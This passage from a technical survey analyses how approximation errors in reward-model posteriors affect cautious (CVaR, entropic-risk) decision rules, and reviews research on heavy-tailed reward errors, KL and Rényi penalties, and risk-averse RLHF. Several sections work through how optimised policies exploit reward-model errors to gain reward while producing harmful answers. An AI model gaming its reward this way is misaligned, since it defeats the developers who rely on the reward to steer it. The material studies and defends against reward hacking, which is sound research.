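The agent's regret, C(a*) − C(â), is therefore at most 2ε, or 2W/α if W is the largest Wasserstein distance for any available answer. At α = 0.05, a distance of 0.1 allows a regret of up to 4 points. If C(a*) exceeds the value of C for every other answer by more than 2ε, the agent picks a* despite the errors. But ε has to bound the error for every answer the agent could choose, including unusual ones that only a long search would find, and the approximation is likely to be worst for those.

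Closeness between weight distributions gives an even weaker guarantee. If the reward is linear in the weights, the distance between two reward distributions can be as large as the distance between the weight distributions times the norm of the answer's feature vector. That norm is √10 for the poor, very long answer in the quality-and-length example, so a distance of 0.1 between weight distributions could become a distance of 0.32 between reward distributions and a difference of 6.3 in the CVaR at α = 0.05.

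Entropic risk has no such bound unless the rewards are bounded. Suppose an answer's reward is certain to be 0, and the approximation wrongly adds a one-in-a-million chance of −30. The Wasserstein distance is 0.00003, and CVaR at α = 0.05 falls by only 0.0006, but entropic risk with β = 1 falls from 0 to −16.2. If the −30 outcome were real and the approximation left it out, an agent using entropic risk would be too optimistic by 16.2.

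### Errors of scale, shape and sampling

For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, CVaR equals μ − kσ, where k depends only on α. The same formula holds for any other fixed shape, with different values of k. The table compares the Gaussian with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails fall off only as a power of the distance from the center. The last column gives the largest k for any distribution, √((1 − α)/α).

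| α | Gaussian | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.76 | 1.68 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 2.24 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 4.04 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 8.90 | 31.6 |

When an approximation gets the posterior's scale wrong, the resulting error in CVaR grows slowly as α falls. If both distributions are Gaussian and the approximation's standard deviation is 0.2 too small, its CVaR is 0.41 too high at α = 5 per cent and 0.67 too high at 0.1 per cent. The Wasserstein bound allows errors of 3.2 and 160. The bound is loose here because it covers the worst case, in which all the movement is in the tail, while a change of scale spreads the movement across the distribution.

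Errors of shape matter little at 10 per cent, where assuming a Gaussian is slightly more cautious than using a Student t. At 0.1 per cent, an agent that assumes a Gaussian when the posterior is a Student t underestimates the shortfall by a factor of 2.6, even though it has the right mean and standard deviation. For a given mean and standard deviation, the shortfall is largest when a fraction α of the probability sits at one very low reward and the rest at one value just above the mean, and it is close to zero when nearly all the probability lies just below the mean and the spread comes from a rare high reward. A correct standard deviation therefore constrains CVaR only weakly at very low α. A Laplace approximation assumes a Gaussian, so its CVaR at 0.1 per cent is largely a consequence of that assumption.

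Ensembles don't assume a shape for the posterior, but they have too few members to show what its shape is. With five members, each carries 20 per cent of the probability, so CVaR at any α of 20 per cent or less is the lowest score. Lowering α from 20 to 0.1 per cent therefore makes an agent no more cautious. Even if the five members were exact draws from a Gaussian posterior, their minimum would on average be only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.40 for the true CVaR at 20 per cent and 3.37 at 0.1 per cent. If reward models with 5 per cent of the posterior probability score an answer as harmful, five draws will miss all of them 77 per cent of the time. A developer would need 59 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

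Penalising the variance uses all five scores, but the variance estimate is noisy. For Gaussian draws its relative error is √(2/(K − 1)), which Hahami and colleagues put at about 71 per cent for K = 5. Reducing this to 10 per cent would take 201 ensemble members. An agent choosing among answers favours those whose spread the ensemble underestimates, so the errors do not average out. If 100 answers have the same mean and true spread, and the ensemble's errors are independent across answers, the answer with the smallest estimated standard deviation will typically appear to have about a quarter of its true spread. In practice the same five networks score every answer, so the errors are correlated and the effect is probably smaller.

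### One formula behind three ensemble rules

Hahami and colleagues show that the three ensemble rules that Coste and colleagues tested (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) all come from entropic risk. In their derivation, an imaginary adversary may replace the posterior p for an answer's reward with any other distribution Q, but pays 1/β for each unit of KL divergence. The value of the answer is the least the adversary can reduce it to:

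min over Q of { E_Q[r] + (1/β) · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, define the distribution Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−βr)/Z, where Z = E_p[e^(−βr)]. It shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the logarithm in the KL divergence gives

KL(Q ‖ Q*) = KL(Q ‖ p) + β · E_Q[r] + log Z.

The expression in braces therefore equals (1/β) · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − (1/β) · log Z. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the minimum is

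−(1/β) · log E_p[e^(−βr)],

which is the entropic risk. CVaR has a similar interpretation, in which the adversary pays nothing but may multiply the probability of any case by at most 1/α. This is the same factor that appears in the Wasserstein bound.

Expanding the entropic formula in powers of β gives

μ − (β/2) · σ² + (β²/6) · κ₃ − …,

where κ₃, the third central moment, is negative when the distribution has a long lower tail. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty, which is exact if the posterior is Gaussian. The other two rules are the limits of entropic risk: the mean for β near zero and the minimum for very large β.

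The variance-penalized score, however, has no lower limit as β grows, and it falls below every member's score once β exceeds 2(μ − min)/σ². For the five scores used earlier (−5, 1, 2, 3 and 4), the sample variance is 12.5, so this happens when β exceeds 0.96.

| β | Entropic risk of the five scores | Mean minus (β/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | −1.99 | −2.13 |
| 1 | −3.39 | −5.25 |
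| 2 | −4.20 | −11.5 |
| 10 | −4.84 | −61.5 |

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to 1/λ, where λ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. A weak penalty of λ = 0.1 would then give this answer a value of −61.5, although no ensemble member scores it below −5. They say no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value.

This is a defect only if the five scores are the whole distribution. If they are draws from a wider posterior, the true entropic risk may well lie below all of them. For a Gaussian posterior with mean 0, standard deviation 4 and β = 1, the entropic risk is exactly −8, but the minimum of five draws averages −4.65. The entropic formula applied to five draws can never give less than their minimum, so here it overestimates the true value by at least 3.35 on average. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles because five scores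 are too few to estimate the later terms of the expansion. For heavy-tailed posteriors, they suggest CVaR instead. A developer with five reward models must therefore choose between a rule that ignores values below the lowest score and the variance penalty, which assumes a Gaussian tail there.

The derivation also shows that the caution comes entirely from adding the adversary, since Bayes' rule alone does not require it. In a different construction, Hahami and colleagues treat each answer as optimal with a probability proportional to e^(r/λ) and average that probability over the posterior. The effective reward becomes λ · log E_p[e^(r/λ)], which is above the mean. With λ = 1, the five scores yield 2.83 instead of −3.39, so the same uncertainty makes the answer more attractive.

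### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The tails discussed so far belong to the posterior for a single answer. The errors of one reward function also have a tail across the answers a policy can give, and this tail affects whether a KL penalty offers any protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as true utility plus an error, and considers heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

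They prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has a mean reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. The proof raises the share of answers with a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c, and leaves the relative probabilities unchanged above and below t. This adds at least about c to the mean reward. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(reward > t)].

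For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. The table shows this for c = 10 and rewards that follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The fifth column gives the highest mean reward that the same KL divergence would allow if the rewards were Gaussian with the same variance.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | KL divergence | Mean reward | Gaussian limit | Rényi divergence, order 2 |
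|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.05 | 15 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.95 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.12 | 16.0 |

In the last row, one answer in 10,000 has an enormous error and the rest are as good as before. If true utility is light-tailed, its average hardly changes.

Taking the minimum over an ensemble offers less protection than one might expect. Suppose five reward models have independent errors, each with this Student t distribution. The probability that all five errors exceed t is the fifth power of the probability that one does, but only its logarithm enters the KL divergence. Going from one model to five raises the divergence from 0.15 to 0.98 for t = 1,000, and from 0.0024 to 0.016 for t = 100,000. As t grows, the divergence still shrinks to zero while the mean error of the minimum stays near 11.

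Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises utility without limit when the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit. Without independence, this result can fail. In their counterexample, utility is standard normal, and the error has mean zero and variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. As the agent demands higher learned rewards, the expected utility of the answers it accepts tends to zero, because mediocre answers with large positive errors outnumber excellent ones.

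Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. A model with 7 billion parameters gave approximately Gaussian rewards to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. A search for token sequences with very high rewards found little to exploit. Producing the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would raise the mean reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The result also leaves ordinary overoptimisation unexplained, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and utility are dependent in practice.

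A different divergence can limit the expected reward where the KL penalty does not. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, which for orders above 1 gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio under the reference model. The last column of the table shows that it rises where the KL divergence falls. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget limits the expected reward when the reward's tail falls at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. The Student t tail is heavier, but at order 2 the reward only needs a finite variance. A budget of 2 would keep the example's mean reward under 4.4.

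Best-of-n automatically satisfies such a limit. It multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n, so its Rényi divergence of any order is at most log n. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model's tokens, Zhang and colleagues found that higher-order Rényi penalties reduced reward inflation and kept the learned reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. Kwa and colleagues' measurements do not establish how often unmodified reward models need this protection.

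Rare errors can be dangerous even without heavy tails. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that gives a good answer almost always and one of K bad answers with total probability p. The true reward is 0 for the good answer and −1 for the bad ones, but the learned reward of a bad answer is +γ. If p = 0.001 and γ = 1, the mean squared error over the model's answers before optimisation is only 0.004. After optimisation, 0.27 per cent of answers are bad with λ = 1, and 96 per cent with λ = 0.1.

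Labelling more ordinary answers is an inefficient way to find such errors. Suppose there are 100 kinds of bad answer and each label corrects only the answer it was given to. According to a theorem in the paper, even with 71,000 labels on ordinary answers, there is a 95 per cent probability that at least 72 per cent of answers would be bad after optimisation with λ = 0.1. About 1,500 labels are enough if the developer samples from what Dandapanthula and colleagues call the envelope. For each answer, they find the highest probability that a policy optimised for any of a set of reward functions near the current one would give it, then sample answers in proportion to those probabilities. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the learned reward with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while using samples from the original model did not. The method assumes that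 the true reward lies near the learned one, which Dandapanthula and colleagues admit one usually cannot verify. A network that generalises from its labels would also need fewer labels than the theorem implies.

### When the magnification is harmless

An error that affects all answers alike changes only the degree of caution. If the approximation halves every standard deviation, then μ − kσ becomes μ − (k/2)σ. An agent set to use a Gaussian CVaR at α = 1 per cent then effectively uses one at 22.5 per cent. Doubling k corrects the error. An error in the shape of the reward distributions is just as easy to correct if every answer's distribution has the same shape, because it too changes only k.

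The harmful errors are those that differ between familiar and unfamiliar answers. Suppose the posteriors are Gaussian, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for a familiar answer, and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 for an unfamiliar one. The results at α = 5 per cent are as follows.

| Reported standard deviations | CVaR, familiar answer | CVaR, unfamiliar answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.5 and 2 | −0.03 | −2.13 | familiar |
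| Both halved: 0.25 and 1 | 0.48 | −0.06 | familiar |
| Unfamiliar one understated: 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.03 | 0.97 | unfamiliar |

In the last row both answers receive the same penalty, so the agent ranks them by their means, as a risk-neutral agent would, whatever the value of α. Lowering α does not help much in less extreme cases either. With α at 5 per cent, the agent picks the unfamiliar answer if its reported standard deviation is below 0.98, and with α at 0.1 per cent, if it is below 0.80. The correct standard deviation is 2, so a severe underestimate leads the agent to pick the unfamiliar answer at either setting.

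The opposite error, overstating the spread on unfamiliar answers, makes the agent reject some good answers. That can be a real loss, but the agent then chooses answers it knows more about. For safety, it matters more that the reported spread rises on unfamiliar answers than that it is exact.

### Fitting the approximation to the decision

Ordinary variational inference chooses an approximation without regard to how the agent will use it. Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes*, note that minimising the KL divergence tends to fit the posterior's largest peak, which may matter little for the decision. They start from the adversarial form of entropic risk, but allow the adversary only distributions from a tractable family. Their method includes as special cases ordinary variational inference and some loss-calibrated methods, which take the decision into account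 during inference. They also prove bounds on how far the resulting decisions can fall short of the best ones with finite data. Restricting the adversary is a drawback for a cautious agent because it limits the damage the adversary can do, so the computed reward is never below the true entropic risk and may be well above it.

Loss-calibrated variational inference adds the expected log utility of the chosen action to the usual objective and optimises the approximation and the action together. The result approximates the posterior multiplied by the utility, so cases with high utility count for more. Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, test this idea on the decision whether to shut down a nuclear reactor whose temperature is uncertain. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one above the meltdown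 point, and the best decision is to shut the reactor down. Gaussian approximations from variational inference and from expectation propagation, which fits the posterior one data point at a time, missed the small peak and led to the reactor being left on, as did loss-calibrated variational inference. Only their loss-calibrated version of expectation propagation led to a shutdown.

Weighting by utility may itself have contributed to the failure. Leaving the reactor on during a meltdown has zero utility, so once the algorithm has provisionally chosen to leave it on, the product of posterior and utility is zero above the meltdown point. This makes the approximation even less likely to cover that region.

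The example was built to show a difference, and Morais and Pillow found much smaller differences in simulations. They generated small classification problems with 15 data points each, gave a missed positive case the lowest possible utility, and varied the penalty for a false alarm. Expectation propagation lost less than 0.2 per cent of the gap between the best and worst possible decisions, and variational inference lost 5 to 15 per cent. The choice of inference algorithm mattered far more than fitting it to the decision through loss calibration, which made no statistically significant difference to either algorithm's results.

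*Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami, 2019) extended the variational method to decisions that are numbers, such as forecasts. Some of its tests used tilted losses, for which the best forecast is a chosen quantile, so they are close to decisions based on value at risk. The method reduced losses by about 1 per cent on a small model of eight schools and by 1 to 4 per cent on music-listening data, where it took roughly ten times as long as ordinary variational inference. The tests covered quantiles from 20 to 80 per cent but not the far tail.

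The method is awkward for reward models because it takes the logarithm of utility. Utility therefore cannot be negative, and adding a constant to all utilities weakens the calibration without changing any decision, yet a reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. For losses with no upper limit, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues replace the maximum with a quantile of the typical losses, between the 50th and the 95th percentile. This keeps a few extreme losses from making the calibration ineffective, but a tail objective depends on those losses.

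### Correcting the decision rule

One can also learn to compensate for the approximation's errors instead of changing the approximation. In *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) trained a small neural network to turn 20 quantiles of each approximate predictive distribution into a decision. They trained it to minimise loss on observed outcomes, with a penalty for deviating from the standard decision rule. On the same music data, this reduced tilted losses by 7 to 24 per cent, much more than loss-calibrated inference had. In a regression problem where variational inference failed badly in 3 of 10 runs, the network made nearly optimal decisions in all three.

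They also tried a simpler correction that changed only which quantile to report, but it brought no notable improvement. If the approximation had merely been too narrow by a common factor, a different quantile should have corrected much of the error, so the errors probably varied from one prediction to another. A single multiplier for caution cannot fix errors of this kind either.

On the music data, the network did no better than the standard rule under squared loss, where the best decision is the mean. The network can also learn to ignore the model. When Kuśmierczyk and colleagues gave an unregularised network predictions from a straight-line model fitted to strongly curved data, the network reproduced the curve.

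The correction is hard to apply to reward models mainly because it requires observed outcomes. A music service can eventually count how often a user played an artist, but people's comparisons of answers do not reveal an answer's true reward. A developer could train the correction on answers that a program or an expert can score. Learning to correct the lowest 1 per cent would require many bad outcomes, and the correction might not work on unfamiliar answers, where the agent needs it most.

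### Error bounds and small KL divergences

An approximation can have a small KL divergence from the posterior and still give a very inaccurate CVaR, so a small divergence is not enough to certify it. Variational inference minimises KL(q ‖ p), where q is the approximation and p the posterior. Suppose q is a standard Gaussian, and under p the reward is drawn from q with probability 0.99 and is −1,000 with probability 0.01. The divergence is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, and would be no larger if the bad reward were −1,000,000. At α = 1 per cent, the CVaR is −2.67 under the approximation and −1,000 under the posterior.

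Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2020), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, prove that smooth, single-peaked distributions have the same problem. A standard Gaussian can have a KL divergence below 0.12 from a Student t distribution whose variance is arbitrarily many times larger. In another of their examples, two Weibull distributions can have a KL divergence below 0.9 even when their means differ by arbitrarily many posterior standard deviations.

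Low quantiles are particularly fragile. Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, calculates how far a distribution must be from a baseline approximation, in KL divergence, before a different decision becomes optimal. For a forecast of the τ-quantile, moving the best forecast to a takes

τ · log(τ/F(a)) + (1 − τ) · log[(1 − τ)/(1 − F(a))],

where F(a) is the probability that the baseline gives to values below a. With a Gaussian baseline, lowering the median by one standard deviation takes a divergence of 0.31. Lowering the 5 per cent quantile by the same amount takes 0.080, the 1 per cent quantile 0.022, and the 0.1 per cent quantile 0.0029. An approximation that looks excellent by its KL divergence could therefore still misplace a low quantile by a standard deviation.

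Plummer proposes judging an approximation by the regret of the decision it leads to, and asking which errors cause the most regret for the least divergence. This is the right question for a cautious agent, but calculating the regret requires the exact posterior, so the framework is more useful for comparing families of approximations in theory than for checking a particular reward model.

The bounds of Huggins and colleagues can be computed without the exact posterior. Variational methods provide a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood of the data, and a related objective provides an upper bound. Twice the gap between them bounds the order-2 Rényi divergence between the posterior and the approximation. Together with the spread of the approximation, this bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances and then takes the square root. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,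 the error in CVaR is at most this distance divided by √α.

Huggins and colleagues tested their bounds on two small models. For the eight-schools model, where the posterior's standard deviation is about 10, a reasonably good approximation had a mean error of 0.14 and a distance bound of 15, which permits a CVaR error of 67 at α = 0.05. Their best result was for a regression with two coefficients and a posterior standard deviation of about 0.9. The actual errors in the mean and standard deviation were around 0.01, but the distance bound was 0.39, which still permits a CVaR error of 1.7. The bounds were useful for detecting bad approximations, but they were too loose to certify a tail measure even when the approximation was nearly perfect.

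Large networks would make this much worse, because the Rényi divergence adds up over independent weights. An adapter with 6 million weights and a divergence of 0.00001 per weight has a total divergence of 60. The distance bound then contains the fourth root of e⁶⁰ − 1, which is about 3 million.

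## Risk-averse training of language models

Several groups have trained language models on tail objectives, or built reward models for that purpose. Most define the tail over the language model's outputs, scored by one fixed reward function, or over annotators' differing judgements. Neither tail reflects the epistemic uncertainty that a posterior over reward functions is meant to represent. The experiments therefore show how tail objectives behave in training, but provide only indirect evidence about posteriors.

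### Training on the worst episodes

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) brought CVaR into RLHF, including for a task about film reviews. CVaR's tail covers prompts and outputs together, and the reward model is fixed in advance.

1. Fine-tune the language model on positive reviews, so that it can already produce some good continuations.
2. In each round, draw 128 prompts, generate one continuation for each, and compute its return, which is the reward minus the KL penalty.
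3. For the first 30 rounds, update the model with PPO on all 128 episodes.
4. Then reduce the number of episodes at a constant rate, always keeping those with the lowest returns, until only a fraction α is left.

The gradual start matters because a model that learns only from its failures rarely learns how a hostile prompt can lead to acceptable text. Chaudhary and colleagues set α to 40 per cent for film reviews and 20 per cent for Wikipedia comments. In the film task, training reached the final number of 52 episodes per round only in the last ten of 194 rounds. The whole run used roughly 73 per cent of the episodes, so the risk aversion was mild.

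The main tests used GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Its task was to complete film reviews positively and to complete Wikipedia comments and web text without toxicity. Public sentiment and toxicity classifiers supplied the rewards and also scored the results. On the prompts with the most negative scores, the average film-review score was −2.47 after step 1, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The size of this gain is uncertain because results varied widely between the three random seeds. On the most toxic Wikipedia prompts, risk-averse training raised the score from 1.69 to 2.06, with little variation between seeds.

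Chaudhary and colleagues also tested the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on film reviews. Averages over all prompts improved as well, although each figure below comes from a single seed.

| Task | Hardest prompts: ordinary, risk-averse | All prompts: ordinary, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51, −1.11 | 1.01, 1.24 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.44, 2.83 | 4.29, 4.58 |

The figures for the hardest prompts are averages over all continuations of those prompts, so they don't measure the CVaR of the outputs or how bad the worst continuations were. The gains also came with a small loss of fluency. On film reviews, GPT-2's perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to good text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

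### The best policy is the same at every α

It is surprising that risk-averse training improved the average, since ordinary RLHF maximises the average return. The explanation probably lies in the limits of training, because in theory the two objectives share a best policy. Chaudhary and colleagues apply the tail to the return

G = r − λ · log(π/π_ref),

so that risk covers the quality of the language as well as the reward. The policy with the highest average return gives each answer the probability π_ref · e^(r/λ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the formula gives G = λ · log Z for every answer to the prompt.

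A policy's CVaR can't exceed its mean return, and the two are equal when the return never varies. The ideal solution of ordinary RLHF is therefore also the best policy for the tail objective at every α. This also holds when episodes are ranked across prompts, because no other policy has a higher average return on the hardest prompts.

A real network shares its weights between prompts and trains for a limited time, so it cannot reach this solution for every prompt. Selecting the worst episodes shifts training toward hard prompts, which may explain the improvement. The two runs may also have ended with different values of λ, because the algorithm adjusts λ to keep the KL divergence of the selected episodes near a target.

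### Choosing the risk level at inference

A model trained at one α cannot be adjusted to be more cautious for medical questions and less cautious for fiction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy that takes α as an input. The tail is defined over the possible outputs for each prompt, again scored by a fixed model.

They use the formula for CVaR as a maximum over a threshold s. A small network predicts s from the prompt and α, and an answer with return G then receives the training signal

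s − max(0, s − G)/α.

With α = 0.2 and s = 1, for example, all answers with returns of 1 or more receive 1, an answer with a return of 0.5 receives −1.5, and one with a return of −1 receives −9. Liu and colleagues make the policy depend on α by learning five sets of adjustments to the attention weights and a small network that mixes them according to α. This worked better than stating α in the prompt, and it adds about 1 per cent to the 70 million weights of their main model.

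They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested at the levels in between. The scores below are for a task that penalises harmful answers; higher is better.

| Policy | CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained by Chaudhary and colleagues' method at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained by the same method at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained by the same method at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
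| Risk-conditioned policy | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single policy nearly matched separately trained ones. But on this task the policy trained at α = 0.1 did almost as well at both levels, so there was little to gain from adjusting α. Liu and colleagues also put the KL penalty inside the return, so here too the ideal policy is the same at every α. The large differences between the fixed policies must therefore come from incomplete optimisation or limited capacity, and a more capable model might respond less to α. Liu and colleagues report comparable results for models with 2.8 and 8 billion weights, but did not design those tests to separate these explanations.

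The film-review results need more caution because two of the figures cannot describe the same set of outputs. Liu and colleagues report that the policy trained at α = 0.9 had a CVaR of 0.29 at α = 0.2 and 0.89 at α = 0.8. The scores are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1. If the worst fifth of the outputs averages 0.29, the worst four fifths can average at most 0.82.

A separate language model rated the answers for safety, as a check on the fixed reward models. On the harmfulness task, the policies trained at the tested level won between 52.5 and 56.4 per cent of comparisons against the risk-conditioned policy. This confirms that the two kinds of policy are similar, but a win rate depends mostly on ordinary answers and does not isolate the worst ones. Liu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which people score several answers to each prompt and the evaluator averages the lowest scores.

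### When the reward model misjudges harm

A tail over outputs contains the lowest-scoring answers, which are not necessarily the worst. Suppose 98.9 per cent of a reference model's answers are harmless and score 1, while 1 per cent are harmful and score −3. The remaining 0.1 per cent are also harmful, but the reward model wrongly rates them as excellent, with a score of 2. The tail at α = 0.05 excludes these misjudged answers, as does the tail at any smaller α.

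What happens to them in training depends partly on where the KL penalty goes. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It applies CVaR only to the cost of the output and keeps the KL penalty separate. For a fixed threshold, the problem then becomes ordinary alignment with a modified cost. If we treat the language example the same way, the best policies give the following shares of harmful answers.

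| λ | Maximising the mean | Maximising CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 96% | almost 100% |

At λ = 0.2, the tail objective works well. It removes the harmful answers that the reward model detects, and it does not favour overrated answers because all scores above the threshold count equally. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is so small that the best policy gives only overrated answers. These answers are all harmful, yet the policy's CVaR is 2, the highest possible value.

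Errors at the lower end have the opposite effect. Below the threshold, the objective multiplies differences in score by 1/α, so training suppresses a good answer that the reward model wrongly scores −3 as strongly as a harmful answer with the same score.

An example from Chaudhary and colleagues shows how text can move out of the low-scoring tail without becoming good. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, and broke off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment score rose from −2.99 for the prompt to 0.69 for the continuation, but the review contradicted itself.

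Even failures that the reward model recognises can enter the tail only if they occur in training. The film-review run generated 24,832 continuations, so a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have occurred only two or three times. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling low-reward outputs more often than the model would produce them. This gives the model more training on rare failures, but only on those that the reward model scores low.

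### Caution over annotators and objectives

Some reward models output a distribution of scores for each answer, so that an agent can be cautious about answers on which people disagree. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues train one version that gives each answer a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that A beats B is

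Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

A larger standard deviation σ pulls the probability that answer A beats its opponent towards one half. If A's mean score is two points higher and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 92 per cent of the time, but if σ_A is 5 it wins only 65 per cent. An answer whose results depend little on the quality of its opponent therefore gets a wide distribution. A second version, the categorical model, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores.

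Siththaranjan and colleagues trained both on a dataset in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, each reward model scored a safe answer and a harmful one.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
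|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, 1% quantile | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Harmful answers to these prompts are often helpful in the narrow sense, so the two kinds of comparison rate them differently and their distributions are wide. A low quantile penalises that width, and for the categorical model it cut the preference for harmful answers by more than half without reducing accuracy. This is the clearest success for a low quantile in language reward models, but Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on it, so they did not test whether the benefit survives optimisation. They also state that the distribution does not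 represent uncertainty from limited data. A harmful answer that both kinds of comparison favour would get a high score and a narrow distribution.

A low quantile over annotators also depends on an arbitrary zero point for each person. In the college chatbot example, mentioning the grant lowers the reward by one point for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 20 for the others. If leaving the grant out counts as zero for everyone, mentioning it has a 1 per cent quantile of −1, so a cautious agent leaves it out. If mentioning it counts as zero for everyone, leaving it out has a 1 per cent quantile of −20, so the agent mentions it. Each user's choices are the same in both cases, so comparisons cannot determine which quantile is right.

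Absolute ratings avoid this problem if raters use the scale in the same way. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, fits 19 quantiles, from 5 to 95 per cent, to ratings of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and safety. To fit the 5 per cent quantile, the loss charges 19 times as much for a prediction that is too high as for one that is equally far too low. The features come from a frozen reward model with 8 billion weights. A second network reads the prompt and gives each attribute m a weight g_m, and the combined quantile at level τ is

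Q(τ) = Σ g_m · Q_m(τ).

This step can hide the conflicts that matter most for safety. Suppose raters agree that an answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and each attribute has weight 0.5. Every combined quantile is then 0.5, so the answer appears to have no tail of low scores. The combined distribution is wide only if ratings vary within an attribute.

Dorka trained a policy using the average of −e^(−βr) over the quantiles as the reward. This ranks individual answers in the same order as entropic risk. Compared with a policy trained on the mean, the risk-averse policy had higher estimated rewards at the 5 to 25 per cent quantiles and a similar expected reward. However, these estimates came from the same reward model used in training, and nobody checked independently whether very bad answers had become rarer. The paper describes the uncertainty as aleatoric, so the lower quantiles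 are again not a tail over plausible reward functions.

### Guarantees for iterated CVaR

Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, prove how fast an agent can learn a cautious policy from comparisons. Their tail is over changes in the environment. At each step, the value of an action is its reward plus the CVaR of the next state's value:

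Q(state, action) = r(state, action) + CVaR_α[V(next state)].

Applying CVaR at every step is more pessimistic than applying it once to the total. If each of two steps independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing one point, the iterated value at α = 0.05 is −2, as if both losses were certain, while the CVaR of the total is −1.05.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward function belongs to a known class, which may be infinite, and that the formula converting reward differences into choice probabilities is known. The transition probabilities must belong to a known class too. In each episode, the algorithm compares the agent's behaviour with a fixed example and keeps the reward functions whose likelihood is close to the best. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy, and over K episodes of H steps it is at most of order

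√(K · H³ / α^(H+1)) · (√(H · D_P) + √(D_R/m)),

ignoring logarithms. D_P and D_R measure the complexity of the transition and reward classes, and m is the smallest slope of the choice formula.

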